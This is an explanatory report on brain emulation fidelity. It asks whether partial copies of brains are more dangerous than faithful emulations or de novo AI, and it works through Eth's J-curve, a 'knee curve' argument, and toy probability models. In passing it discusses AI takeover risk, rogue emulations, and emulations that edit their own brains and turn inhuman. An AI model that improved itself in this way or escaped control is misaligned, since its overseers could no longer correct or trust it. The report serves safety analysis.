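# Non-monotonic safety across levels of brain emulation fidelity

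## Brain emulation, brain-inspired AI and what fidelity means

Brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce the workings of a brain in a computer program. Most people who pursue it want a research tool for neuroscience. It has also attracted people who worry about artificial intelligence, because a program that copies a human brain might keep human concerns along with human abilities. Some writers think, however, that a partial copy would be more dangerous than either a complete one or a machine with nothing of the brain in it. If they are right, a closer copy is not always safer, even though each step towards the original seems to bring the machine closer to caring about what people care about.

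*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, mentions among the motives for the work the hope that AI whose architecture mirrors our own might be easier to align with human values. It doesn't pursue the idea, since it sets ethical and social questions aside. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons writes that this hope was his main reason for entering the field, and that he has become less certain of it given how fast AI is developing.

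### Four kinds of machine

A whole brain emulation is a program that copies one person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would, over long periods. None exists. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap whose definitions the 2025 survey still uses, describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building from the scan a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. An emulation of a retired schoolteacher should recognise her former pupils, hold her opinions, and still be able to change those opinions a year later.

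A partial brain emulation reproduces some parts or working principles of a brain, but not enough to be the person with that brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one example, a model of the human cerebellum that Yamazaki and colleagues ran on Japan's K supercomputer. The model has 68 billion neurons, about four fifths as many as a whole human brain, and its makers tested one behaviour, a reflexive eye movement.

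Neuromorphic AI takes much of its functioning from the brain without copying any particular person. Toy versions appeared in September 2026, when hobbyists trained programs around a newly published fruit fly connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which). *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes one that plays Beat Saber, though its maker says it handles a single track and does not generalise to others. A serious version might use the learning rules of the human cortex in an engineered agent. The boundary with partial emulation is blurred, because a partial emulation used as an AI system is also neuromorphic AI.

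Neuromorphic chips are processors with brain-like circuits, which engineers hope will run large brain models more efficiently. The programs on these chips may not be based on any brain, and neuromorphic AI can run on ordinary graphics processors.

De novo AI is AI that people design or train without copying a brain. It includes today's large language models, which can finish a sentence as a person would. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without reproducing the feathers and muscles of birds.

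### Emulation and simulation

A language model can still imitate one person rather well, so we cannot tell a copy from an imitation by behaviour alone. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a model trained on somebody's diary that could convincingly reproduce the author's style and views. If a friend asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain.

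Sandberg and Bostrom give the distinction a formal shape. Let a system's state *x* change by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and let a function *g* turn the state into outputs *O*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding for a brain, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the two systems diverge. A softer, workable standard is that the copy should stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

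In their 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues similarly define an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The definition leaves that level unspecified. They treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one. Whole brain emulation in the sense above also requires a lasting match to one person.

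The difference caused a public quarrel in March 2026. The start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating beside a display of simulated brain activity, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the simulation alternates between the brain model and the body in steps of 15 milliseconds. The activity of a few hand-picked neurons selects a command such as "turn" or "groom", and controllers already trained to imitate fly movements carry it out. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a rebuttal published within weeks, objects that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies makes the related complaint that a body programmed to balance and walk can compensate for wrong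 signals from the brain model and so hide its failures.

Andregg defended himself by saying that uploading comes in levels. According to the rebuttal, that would make every model with some real brain wiring in it a "partial upload". Andregg is right that copying comes in degrees, but the video could not show how much of the fly's behaviour came from the copied brain.

### The dimensions of fidelity

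Fidelity is how closely a system reproduces a brain, and no single scale captures it. People usually think of it as spatial detail. Sandberg and Bostrom use eleven levels, adapted from a set John Fiala presented at a workshop in Oxford in May 2007.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional modules, wired in the pattern common to the species |
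| 3. Analog network population | Time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in parts of cells |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of assembled proteins |
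| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models near the top of the table need little data but a deep understanding of what each part of the brain does. Models further down need less understanding but vastly more data and computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom think it entirely possible to know every component and interaction in a brain without learning how these produce intelligence. A team could therefore run a mind without being able to explain how it works.

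How detailed a copy of a brain must be depends on scale separation. A copy can leave out finer-scale events only if the coarser-scale events are insensitive to their details. Computers have this property, so an emulator can reproduce a chip's logic and ignore its electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, and if brains also lacked it at every usable scale, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

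In an informal poll, workshop participants generally favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suspected that the first emulations would need elements of levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would require at least level 4, and that capturing the brain's full computation would probably require level 6 or finer. Others put the minimum for individuality at level 5. These are the opinions of a small group (Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name). Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the question of which biological details are necessary as central and unresolved.

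Coverage, meaning which regions the copy includes, is a separate matter. The 2025 survey counts a model as "whole brain" if it has at least 90% of the neurons, but a neuron count is a poor guide to whether a copy has the parts that shape its behavior. Of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain, about 69 billion are in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. That leaves under one billion for all other regions, including the brainstem and the hypothalamus. A model could omit all of those other regions and still pass with about 99% of the neurons, while one that lacked only the cerebellum would fail.

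A copy can also start out accurate and then drift. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, and the networks predicted its neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. A copy of a person would need to stay accurate for years. A brain rewires itself over that time, so the copy would have to learn as well. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on how long a stretch of learning they reproduce, from seconds to years, and on whether their connections stay fixed or can grow and disappear. A copy with fixed connections might be able to hold a conversation but form no lasting memory of it.

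Emulations also differ in whether they reproduce a particular brain. In Sandberg and Bostrom's hierarchy of success, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, while an "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and retains most of its memories and skills. The first connectome of *C. elegans* was generic because its makers pieced it together from five animals. A generic human emulation would have no past conduct from which to judge its character.

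The remaining dimension is how much of the model comes from measurement. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but, as Mineault explains, not the strength or delay of those synapses, or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers take these values from the literature, guess them, or fit them, which means adjusting them until the output resembles recordings. A 2024 model of the fly brain by Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same parameters and fitted one global constant for synaptic strength. Other projects use machine learning to set whatever nobody could measure, which this report calls gap-filling. With any kind of fitting, different settings can produce the same output, so a good match to the recordings does not prove that the underlying mechanism is right.

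In practice, a model can do well on some of these dimensions and poorly on others. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten of them, and no model did well on all. The starkest example is a 2024 run at Fudan University, which simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain for about five minutes of biological time on some 14,000 graphics processors. It covers the whole brain, but its connections are educated guesses from scans in cubes three millimetres wide, and according to Schons it has only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses per neuron as a real brain. A copy of intermediate fidelity could be a model like this, a perfect cortex without the brain regions beneath it, or a copy of a person that is exact except that it cannot learn, so any claim about its safety has to name the dimension on which it falls short.

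### Capability, motivation and considered values

Capability is what a system can do, including learning and solving new problems. Motivation is what it is driven to seek or avoid, and in people that includes social feelings such as compassion. The two can vary separately, as when a brilliant surgeon is indifferent to her patients. Tests of a brain copy tend to measure capability and leave motivation as an assumption. For example, one of Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria is that the emulation can fill a social role, such as doing all the tasks of a job normally held by a human. A copy might do that for years without its employers finding out what it would do with more power.

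The fly models show, on a small scale, that a model can reproduce the machinery of a behaviour while leaving out much of what normally governs it. In the model by Shiu and colleagues, activating the sugar-sensing neurons drives the motor neuron that extends the proboscis. A living fly's response also depends on hunger, satiety, arousal and mating state, and Eon Systems acknowledges that such internal states are largely missing from the model. The modellers were simplifying, so this is not evidence about what a more ambitious copy would lose.

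Motivation also differs from considered values, which are the things a person endorses on reflection. A smoker may want a cigarette and sincerely believe he should not have one. Reflection draws on memory and reasoning as well as feeling, so a flawed copy of him could keep the craving but lose his reservations about smoking. It could also retain the ability to state his values without any motivation to act on them.

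### How far emulation has come

No existing model has all the components that Schons considers necessary: the wiring, some non-neuronal cells and modulators such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience. For *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, researchers have roughly ten connectomes and simulated worms that crawl, but the best recordings still capture only half the neurons. Several larval zebrafish brains have been imaged with electron microscopes, and researchers are still tracing their neurons. Work on the fruit fly is furthest along. The model by Shiu and colleagues agreed with experiments on 91% of 164 predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, and in September 2026 the journal *Cell* published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with some 166,700 neurons. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese news report,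 notes that this map preserves the connections through the neck by which the brain controls the body. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary by the survey's team, suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports a more ambitious plan by Eon to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

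Work on the human brain is far behind. The largest piece mapped at the level of synapses is again about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain, and its first release included only 104 fully checked cells. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging an entire human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. More money could help with imaging, but they think it will probably never be possible to record the activity of every neuron in a living human brain. The makers of a human emulation would probably have direct measurements of activity from only a small part of the brain. They would have to infer how the other neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably even in small animals. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

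## The argument that partial copies are the most dangerous

If a faithful copy of a human brain is decades away, the people trying to make one will spend those decades with something less faithful. The case for regarding these in-between machines as the most dangerous combines claims about values, about engineering and about the course of research. In steps, it goes like this:

1. A faithful copy of a person keeps that person's values.
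2. Engineers can give safe goals to a machine with a clean design, because they understand how it works.
3. A partial copy has neither protection. It is too messy for engineers to align (that is, to give it the goals they intend) and too incomplete to have inherited human values.
4. Capability survives coarser copying than motivation does, so a partial copy can be as able as a human without caring about what humans care about.
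5. Work on brain emulation will yield partial copies before it yields faithful ones.

The argument also needs the last two steps. If capability and motivation disappeared together, a half-copied brain would just be a harmless program that doesn't work. If faithful copies could come first, the dangerous partial copies might never be built. The list is a reconstruction, however, and not all the writers it draws on accept every step.

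### Where the premises come from

Anna Salamon gave the plainest statement of the idea that copies inherit values in her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presented work she had done with Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as able as people in most respects. Salamon said that emulations are a fairly known quantity compared with AI because "They have our values". Her slide at that point showed soldiers marching, as a reminder that human values have their downsides.

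Salamon asked whether having emulations first would improve the odds of a good outcome, and she thought it probably would. She was not arguing that partial copies are the worst case. Suppose the leading team in an arms race is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If that team gets emulations that run a thousand times faster than a biological brain, its four years become four thousand years of thinking time, which it can use to work on safety.

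Two of her remarks nevertheless suggest a danger at intermediate fidelity. She warns that emulations could try to improve themselves by editing their own brains, which "can become inhuman fast". A project could therefore reach the safe end of the range and then move back towards the middle. She also notes that the three inputs to emulation (computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) all speed up brain-like AI as well. She felt least sure about whether anyone could make emulation arrive first.

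Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, argued more directly against partial copies. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, he compares several routes to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In one, programmers add a few more of the brain's basic principles to those already known, such as learning from reward, and "clobber together" a neuromorphic AI without getting the biology exactly right. Bostrom would rather they worked from first principles. A student who works out exam answers has to understand more than one who copies a classmate, and he wants the builders of the first human-level AI to understand it well enough to prove theorems about how it will behave as it grows more capable.

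In that passage, Bostrom worries that builders won't understand their machines, whatever the cause. He objects to brute-force methods, such as evolving programs with huge amounts of computing power, for the same reason. His argument therefore favours machines that people understand deeply, a much smaller class than machines built without drawing on the brain. A de novo AI that emerged from a vast training run would not obviously qualify.

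In the same article, Bostrom accepts that a good enough emulation could keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he thinks a cruder process would likely produce "a distorted human-ish mind" first, and that efforts to emulate a brain would probably lead to neuromorphic AI even before that. These two early products might go wrong in different ways. The distorted mind might keep the original person's temper but lose his patience. The makers of a neuromorphic AI would have no original to compare it with, since it wouldn't be a copy of anyone.

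Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses the question at greater length in chapter 14. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary written for an online reading group, the chapter suggests that an emulation might need higher fidelity to inherit human values than to be an economically useful agent. If so, commercial incentives could make the problem worse. A firm that rents out emulated accountants has good reason to improve its copies until they do the accounts correctly, but much less reason to keep improving them until they would also feel bad about cheating a client.

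The chapter also casts doubt on how safe the faithful copy would be. Humans are often not very nice, and Bostrom does not assume that human nature is a good template for something more powerful than a human. He adds that we understand ordinary people far better than we would understand modified emulations. The argument about partial copies can still hold despite these doubts, because it requires only that the faithful copy be safer than the partial one. But if the faithful copy is less safe than supposed, the dip in safety is smaller.

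### Eth's J-curve

Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, drew the argument as a graph. The horizontal axis is similarity to the human brain, so de novo AI belongs towards the left, neuromorphic AI in between and whole brain emulation at the right. The vertical axis is expected safety. A dotted line slopes downwards because more brain-like machines tend to be messier and therefore harder to align with whatever values their makers choose. A dotted curve slopes upwards because machines especially similar to a brain already contain human values. Eth combines the two effects in a solid J-shaped curve, which falls at first and then rises above its starting point.

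The graph illustrates a chain of reasoning and is not based on measurements. Its line for messiness never rises again. Eth allows that an emulation may be even messier than a neuromorphic AI, but he ranks it as safer because of traits it has inherited, such as compassion. If an emulation failed to inherit those traits, nothing would offset its messiness, and it would belong at the bottom of the graph.

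Eth also compares only machines that have reached human level, since his subject is the different routes to AGI. He therefore assumes that a machine in the middle of the graph can be fully capable. The assumption is reasonable for his comparison, but it means the J-curve cannot support the claim that capability survives coarse copying. Someone who doubts that claim could accept the graph and still argue that no machine will ever fall in the middle of it.

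A more awkward problem is that the horizontal axis reduces the several dimensions of fidelity to one, "similarity to the human brain." Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. A generic brain with all the usual human drives might be as compassionate as most people and lack only personal memories. A copy of one woman's cortex, without the regions beneath it, might have her memories but very little of her concern for others. It isn't obvious which is more similar to a human brain, and their order on the axis would change the shape of the curve.

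The width of the dip is also disputed. Eth thinks small mistakes in an emulation may be tolerable, because brains are resilient to small disturbances. He adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies, so they could screen an emulation more easily than anyone could screen a de novo AI. If he is right, safety should recover well before a copy is perfect. Others expect human decency to depend on many separate features of the brain, so a copy lacking any one of them could be dangerous. On that view, safety recovers only when a copy is nearly perfect, and nearly all imperfect copies fall inside the dip.

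Eth and Bostrom also disagree about the two ends of the J. According to Eth, Bostrom leans towards having de novo AI before emulations. Bostrom reasons that de novo AI will eventually be the most powerful kind, since the brain's architecture does not constrain it. Humanity must therefore go through the dangerous arrival of de novo AI at some point, and having emulations first would add a second dangerous arrival without removing that one.

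Eth replies that the order of arrival affects how dangerous whichever technology arrives second will be. If people chose to copy clever and conscientious individuals, the emulations could work on aligning de novo AI and think much faster than biological researchers, typically about a thousand times faster by an estimate Eth cites from the economist Robin Hanson. Eth also expects a rogue emulation to be easier to stop than a rogue de novo AI, because the world already has billions of human-level minds, none of which has taken over, and because the tangled structure of a brain would make an emulation slow to improve itself. Eth concedes that a world of emulations could be fiercely competitive, with market forces favoring profitable workers over ethical ones and firms tempted to treat safeguards as a luxury.

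According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom accepts part of this reply. He expects a later transition from emulations to AI to be less explosive, and he says control is probably easier when the controllers are closer in ability to what they control. He concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk over both transitions is unclear. This doesn't settle whether safety dips at intermediate fidelity, because it could be lowest there whichever end is higher. If Bostrom were right, the graph would look more like a mirrored J.

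### The knee curve

A forum post from 2026 describes a similar-looking curve but reaches it by a different argument. It argues that research on whole brain emulation does more harm than good by default. The curve plots how much good or harm a research programme does to humanity against how much of the problem of emulation it has solved. According to the post, solving nearly everything would be great, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% would be "quite bad". The value of the work falls below zero, stays there for almost the whole range and rises only when the programme fully succeeds. The author calls this a "knee curve". The percentages roughly mean more than a little and less than nearly all, and nobody has measured them.

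Eth's graph has a de novo AI at its left end, whereas the knee curve begins with no machine, only a programme that has not yet achieved or changed anything. The author considers the knee curve's starting point perilous because they expect that superhuman AI, if built, would most likely wipe out humanity, and they think alignment work has so far failed to show how to build a safe one. The knee curve therefore does not need the premise that engineers can align a clean design, which the J-curve relies on to raise its left end.

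At intermediate levels of fidelity, the harm comes from what other people do with the results. The author uses the term "partial brain emulation" broadly, for anything that embodies some of what makes human brains powerful. A long-running, accurate simulation of one neuron would count, although one neuron has no motives that could go wrong. The author worries that AI developers would adopt such pieces, or the tools for making them, and combine them with ordinary training to build more powerful systems sooner. Even knowing that something can be done might help them.

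The curve ends high on the right because a copied person could make themselves more intelligent and is then expected, somehow, to protect everyone else from dangerous AI. The post admits that such a person would be cut off from humanity and might be corrupted by power, but argues that the danger from AI makes the gamble worthwhile. One commenter thought this too generous, since very unequal societies have seldom treated their weaker members well, and a few enhanced emulations would have a greater advantage over the rest of us than any ruling class in history has had over its subjects.

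The author considers some partial copies more harmful than others, and the argument mainly concerns those that capture how a brain learns and works out new things. The author suspects that a copy that was accurate for thirty seconds but could not form new concepts or lasting memories would be about as useful as a present-day language model, so AI developers would gain little by taking it over. A programme might map half the neurons in a brain without having worked out how to reproduce any of its ability to learn.

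### Systems, order of arrival and research programmes

The two curves look alike, and people can easily cite them as though they supported each other. They answer different questions. Three claims are in play, and a person can consistently hold any one of them while doubting the other two:

- **About systems:** among machines of similar capability, a partial copy is less safe than either a faithful copy or a de novo AI.
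- **About order of arrival:** partial copies will come before faithful ones.
- **About research programmes:** working towards emulation does more harm than good.

Eth's graph illustrates the claim that partial copies are the most dangerous systems, which does not by itself condemn the research. A half-built bridge is more dangerous than a finished one or no bridge at all, but engineers can build bridges safely by keeping traffic off until the work is done. Similarly, a partial copy could be extremely unsafe and still do no harm if its makers never ran it at full strength or gave it any power. The argument against the research therefore also needs the premise that somebody will use a partial copy too early.

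The inference also fails in the other direction. If neuromorphic AI were exactly as safe as de novo AI, Eth's graph would have no dip, but the knee curve could keep its shape. The knee curve is low in the middle because partial results hasten any kind of powerful AI at a time when nobody knows how to align it. Evidence that a brain-like machine would have decent motives would therefore greatly weaken the case for the J-curve, but it would not address most of the worry about hastening AI.

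The claim about order is the best supported, at least where it compares partial copies with faithful ones. Brain research tends to advance piecemeal because some parts of a brain are easier to reach, more uniform or better understood than others. A team able to copy an entire cortex could presumably have copied a small piece of it first. A faithful copy would come first only if a project resembled building a scanner that yields no data for 95% of the effort and then a complete brain at the end. This is conceivable, but emulation research has so far produced partial wiring diagrams and models of single behaviours.

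A less obvious argument supports the same conclusion. People who want emulations as a safeguard against AI must believe that an emulated human could do something important that existing AI cannot. The project must therefore eventually put that extra ability into a computer, and it may well do so before the copy is faithful in other respects. A commenter on the 2026 post objected that AI companies are improving their systems quickly enough without help from neuroscience. The author replied that if the companies already had everything a brain could teach them, an emulation would have no advantage to use on humanity's behalf.

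Eth gives a reason to be somewhat cautious about how much emulation research would spill over into neuromorphic AI. He notes that neuromorphic AI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation requires more knowledge of its details. A laboratory could in principle gather those details for years without learning the principles that an AI developer would want. The amount of spillover would then depend on the kind of research the programme does, which a single figure for progress cannot show.

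Whether partial copies will come before capable de novo AI is a separate question, and the outlook has changed since Bostrom and Eth wrote, because de novo systems are now far ahead of anything copied from a brain. If they reach human level first, the partial copy will enter a world that already contains powerful machines and could make little difference. The 2026 post accepts a version of this point. If some other group had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms, an emulation project could add little further danger, and racing to finish one might make sense.

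The value of a research programme also depends on how likely it is to finish. Suppose, as an invented example, that a completed emulation would do 10 units of good and a programme that stalled partway would do 2 units of harm. If the probability of finishing is *p*, the expected value is 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above one in six. A curve with a long, harmful middle therefore does not by itself make the research a bad bet. The post argues that it is a bad bet because finishing is so hard that a programme which makes real progress will most likely stop in the middle. Someone who accepted the entire knee curve but was more hopeful about finishing could reach the opposite conclusion.

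Eth reports that Bostrom thought it might be better to promote de novo AI even if emulation were safer, because work on emulation could produce neuromorphic AI instead. Eth agrees as a general rule but thinks particular technologies may be exceptions. He would speed up emulation only in ways that help it substantially more than they help neuromorphic AI, so that the chance of neuromorphic AI coming first does not rise. Salamon had acknowledged in her talk that the same inputs would speed up both, but she could not say which they would speed up more.

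## When the middle is worse than both ends: a worked model

As a machine comes closer to copying a brain, one kind of protection fades and another appears. Whether safety dips at intermediate fidelity depends on how quickly the first fades and how late the second appears. Two small models, made for this report with invented numbers, help show which assumptions matter. They illustrate what follows from those assumptions and do not estimate any real risk.

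In both models, fidelity *f* runs from 0, where nothing comes from a brain, to 1, a faithful copy of a person. Both use the logistic function:

*s*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*))

This rises smoothly from almost 0 to almost 1, passing 0.5 at *x* = 0. Written as *s*(20(*f* − *m*)), it describes a property that is unlikely at low fidelity, has an even chance of being present at *f* = *m*, and is nearly certain well above *m*. Most of the rise, from 0.05 to 0.95, happens within 0.15 of *m*.

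### Model 1: machines of equal ability

Suppose that every machine is as able as a human, whatever its fidelity, as in Eth's J-curve. It could have good motivation because its makers succeeded in aligning it, with probability *E*, or because it inherited human values, with probability *H*:

*E* = *e*(1 − *f*),  *H* = *s*(20(*f* − *m*))

Here *e* is the engineers' chance of success with a purely artificial machine. Their chance falls in a straight line to zero as the machine becomes more brain-like and therefore messier. The number *m* is the value threshold, the fidelity at which a copy has an even chance of keeping recognisably human motivation. If either protection is enough, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance of good motivation is:

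*P* = 1 − (1 − *E*)(1 − *H*)

With *e* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.85, engineers do fairly well with artificial machines, and human values appear only in quite accurate copies. At *f* = 0, the chance of good motivation is 0.60. By *f* = 0.69, the engineers' chance has dropped to 0.19 and the chance of inherited values is still only 0.04, so the combined chance is 0.22. The chance of inherited values then rises quickly, and a faithful copy has a 0.95 chance of good motivation.

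| *e* | *m* | Chance at *f* = 0 | Lowest chance | Fidelity at lowest chance | Chance at *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The dip in the top row is both deep and wide. A copy's chance of good motivation returns to 0.60 only at a fidelity of about 0.86, so it is lower across most of the scale than at the artificial end.

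With *e* = 0.1, the dip almost vanishes, because the chance of being safe still halves but was already low. Anyone who thinks that nobody knows how to align advanced AI should choose a low *e*. They would then expect almost every machine short of a faithful copy to be unsafe, and wouldn't expect partly human machines to be much worse than the others.

With *m* = 0.3, human values appear in crude copies, while the engineers still have a good chance of success. The first protection takes effect before the second has weakened much, and safety is about 0.53 at its lowest.

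The curve's slope is (1 − *H*)(20*H*(1 − *E*) − *e*), so the curve falls while 20*H*(1 − *E*) is smaller than *e* and rises afterwards. If 20*H*(1 − *E*) already exceeds *e* at *f* = 0, the curve never dips. For *e* = 0.6, this happens when *m* is below about 0.13.

The dip also depends on the engineers doing worse as machines become more brain-like. If their chance of success stayed at 0.6 at every level of fidelity, inherited values could only add to it, and safety would never fall. Anyone arguing for the dip must therefore show both that clean designs can be made safe and that partly human designs are harder to make safe.

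All of these cases assume that a faithful copy is almost certain to be well motivated. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, questions whether even a perfect emulation would remain trustworthy in the very unusual circumstances it would face. If *H* is halved at every fidelity, with *e* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.85, the faithful copy falls to 0.48, below the artificial machine's 0.60. The lowest value, now 0.20, is still in the middle, but the faithful copy is no longer the best option.

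### Model 2: machines of varying ability

Model 1 cannot tell us whether a machine in the middle would work. Let *C* be the chance that a copy is as able as a human, and let *c* be the capability threshold, where that chance is one half. A copy is dangerous if it is able but lacks human motivation:

*C* = *s*(20(*f* − *c*)),  danger = *C*(1 − *H*)

This model leaves out engineering. It also redefines *f* = 0 as an emulation project that has not yet produced anything that works, so the danger there is close to zero.

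As fidelity rises, *C* goes up and (1 − *H*) comes down. The two curves are mirror images, so their product peaks halfway between the thresholds, where it equals *s*(10(*m* − *c*))². The height of the peak depends only on the gap between the thresholds. With the value threshold fixed at 0.85, the results are:

| Capability threshold *c* | Peak danger | Fidelity at peak | Danger at *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
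| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.675 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.775 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

If copies become capable at a fidelity of 0.5 but gain human motivation only at 0.85, nearly every copy between those points is capable and lacks human motivation. If human motivation comes first, copies will probably have it by the time they can do much. A gap of only 0.09 between capability and later human motivation is enough for a peak danger of one half.

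The figure of 0.25 for equal thresholds assumes that ability and human motivation are independent. At *f* = 0.85, half of all copies are able and half lack human motivation, so a quarter are able and lack human motivation. But the two properties might depend on the same features of the brain. If they are so tightly linked that every able copy also has human motivation when the thresholds are equal, the danger disappears. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the source of the knee curve, describes it as very unlikely that the link is so tight that a project either fails to make anything useful or makes something that is basically a human. For the wide gap in the top row, the strength of the link hardly matters, because even the tightest possible link leaves the peak at 0.94.

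### The conditions for a dip

Partial copies are worse than both ends only if engineering works well on artificial machines but markedly less well on partly brain-like ones, and human values appear only at fidelities too high to make up the difference. The capability threshold must also be lower than the value threshold, because otherwise most of the badly motivated machines in the middle won't work.

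We can check this at *f* = 0.69, the lowest point in the top row of the Model 1 table. With a capability threshold of 0.5, a copy at that fidelity has a 98% chance of being as able as a human, so somebody could really build the machines at the low point. With a threshold of 0.95, the chance is under 1%, so those machines would hardly ever exist.

People can therefore doubt that there is much of a dip for very different reasons. One person might think that engineers will fail with every kind of machine, another that they will succeed with every kind, and a third that a copy too crude to reproduce a person's kindness will also fail to reproduce their intelligence. The first is pessimistic about artificial AI, while the other two are not especially worried about partial copies.

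### Why the dip belongs to a path

Both models put fidelity on a single scale, which is their least realistic feature. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes an emulation's accuracy as the result of many design choices that affect one another. For example, modellers divide a neuron into short compartments and calculate the voltage in each. Nobody can say in advance whether doubling the number of compartments would improve a copy as much as storing its numbers more precisely. Failing to detect some of the synapses in a scan might cause a different kind of loss, by erasing some of the person's memories.

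Linssen and Koene propose measuring fidelity by comparing the copy's results on a large set of tests with the original's. Most of their behavioural tests measure ability, though a few cover social behaviour. A team that simply averaged the scores could greatly raise its copy's fidelity score without improving the copy's motivation.

Suppose instead that fidelity has two dimensions: *a* for the cortex, which supplies ability, and *d* for the parts of the brain that supply innate drives. Keeping the thresholds at 0.5 and 0.85, the danger becomes:

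danger = *s*(20(*a* − 0.5)) × (1 − *s*(20(*d* − 0.85)))

Every project starts with nothing (*a* = *d* = 0) and aims to finish with a faithful copy (*a* = *d* = 1), but its peak danger depends on the order in which it builds the two parts. If it improves both at the same rate, danger peaks at 0.94, as in Model 2. If it completes the cortex before starting on the drives, danger reaches almost 1.00, because it has built a fully able machine with no human drives. If it completes the drives first, danger stays near zero until it adds the cortex and then climbs to 0.05, the danger of the finished copy, so this route avoids the dip in safety.

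Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, recommends the safer order for a closely related problem in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023). He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex, and a steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies innate drives. He wants researchers to work out how the steering subsystem produces human social instincts before they work out the cortex's learning algorithms, ideally long before. In the opposite order, people would have algorithms powerful enough for human-level AI but wouldn't know how to give them a drive to be compassionate.

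Byrnes is writing about understanding the brain, which could help even if nobody ever copied one. Engineers who understood compassion could try to build it into a machine that was otherwise only loosely based on the brain. In Model 1, their chance of success would then fall less steeply in the middle.

He also thinks that neuroscientists are working in the wrong order. He says that almost all the best researchers with a talent for AI and algorithms study the cortex and other learning parts of the brain, and that the cortex is easier to understand because it is more uniform. If he is right, a project that took the easiest steps first would move towards the most dangerous corner of the two-dimensional model.

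But copying the drives first might not be enough. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's theory, explains that the steering subsystem has no concept of a friend or a colleague. In his theory, circuits in the learning subsystem gradually link such concepts to innate reactions. An accurate set of drives attached to a crude cortex might therefore produce a machine that feels something like affection but directs it at the wrong things.

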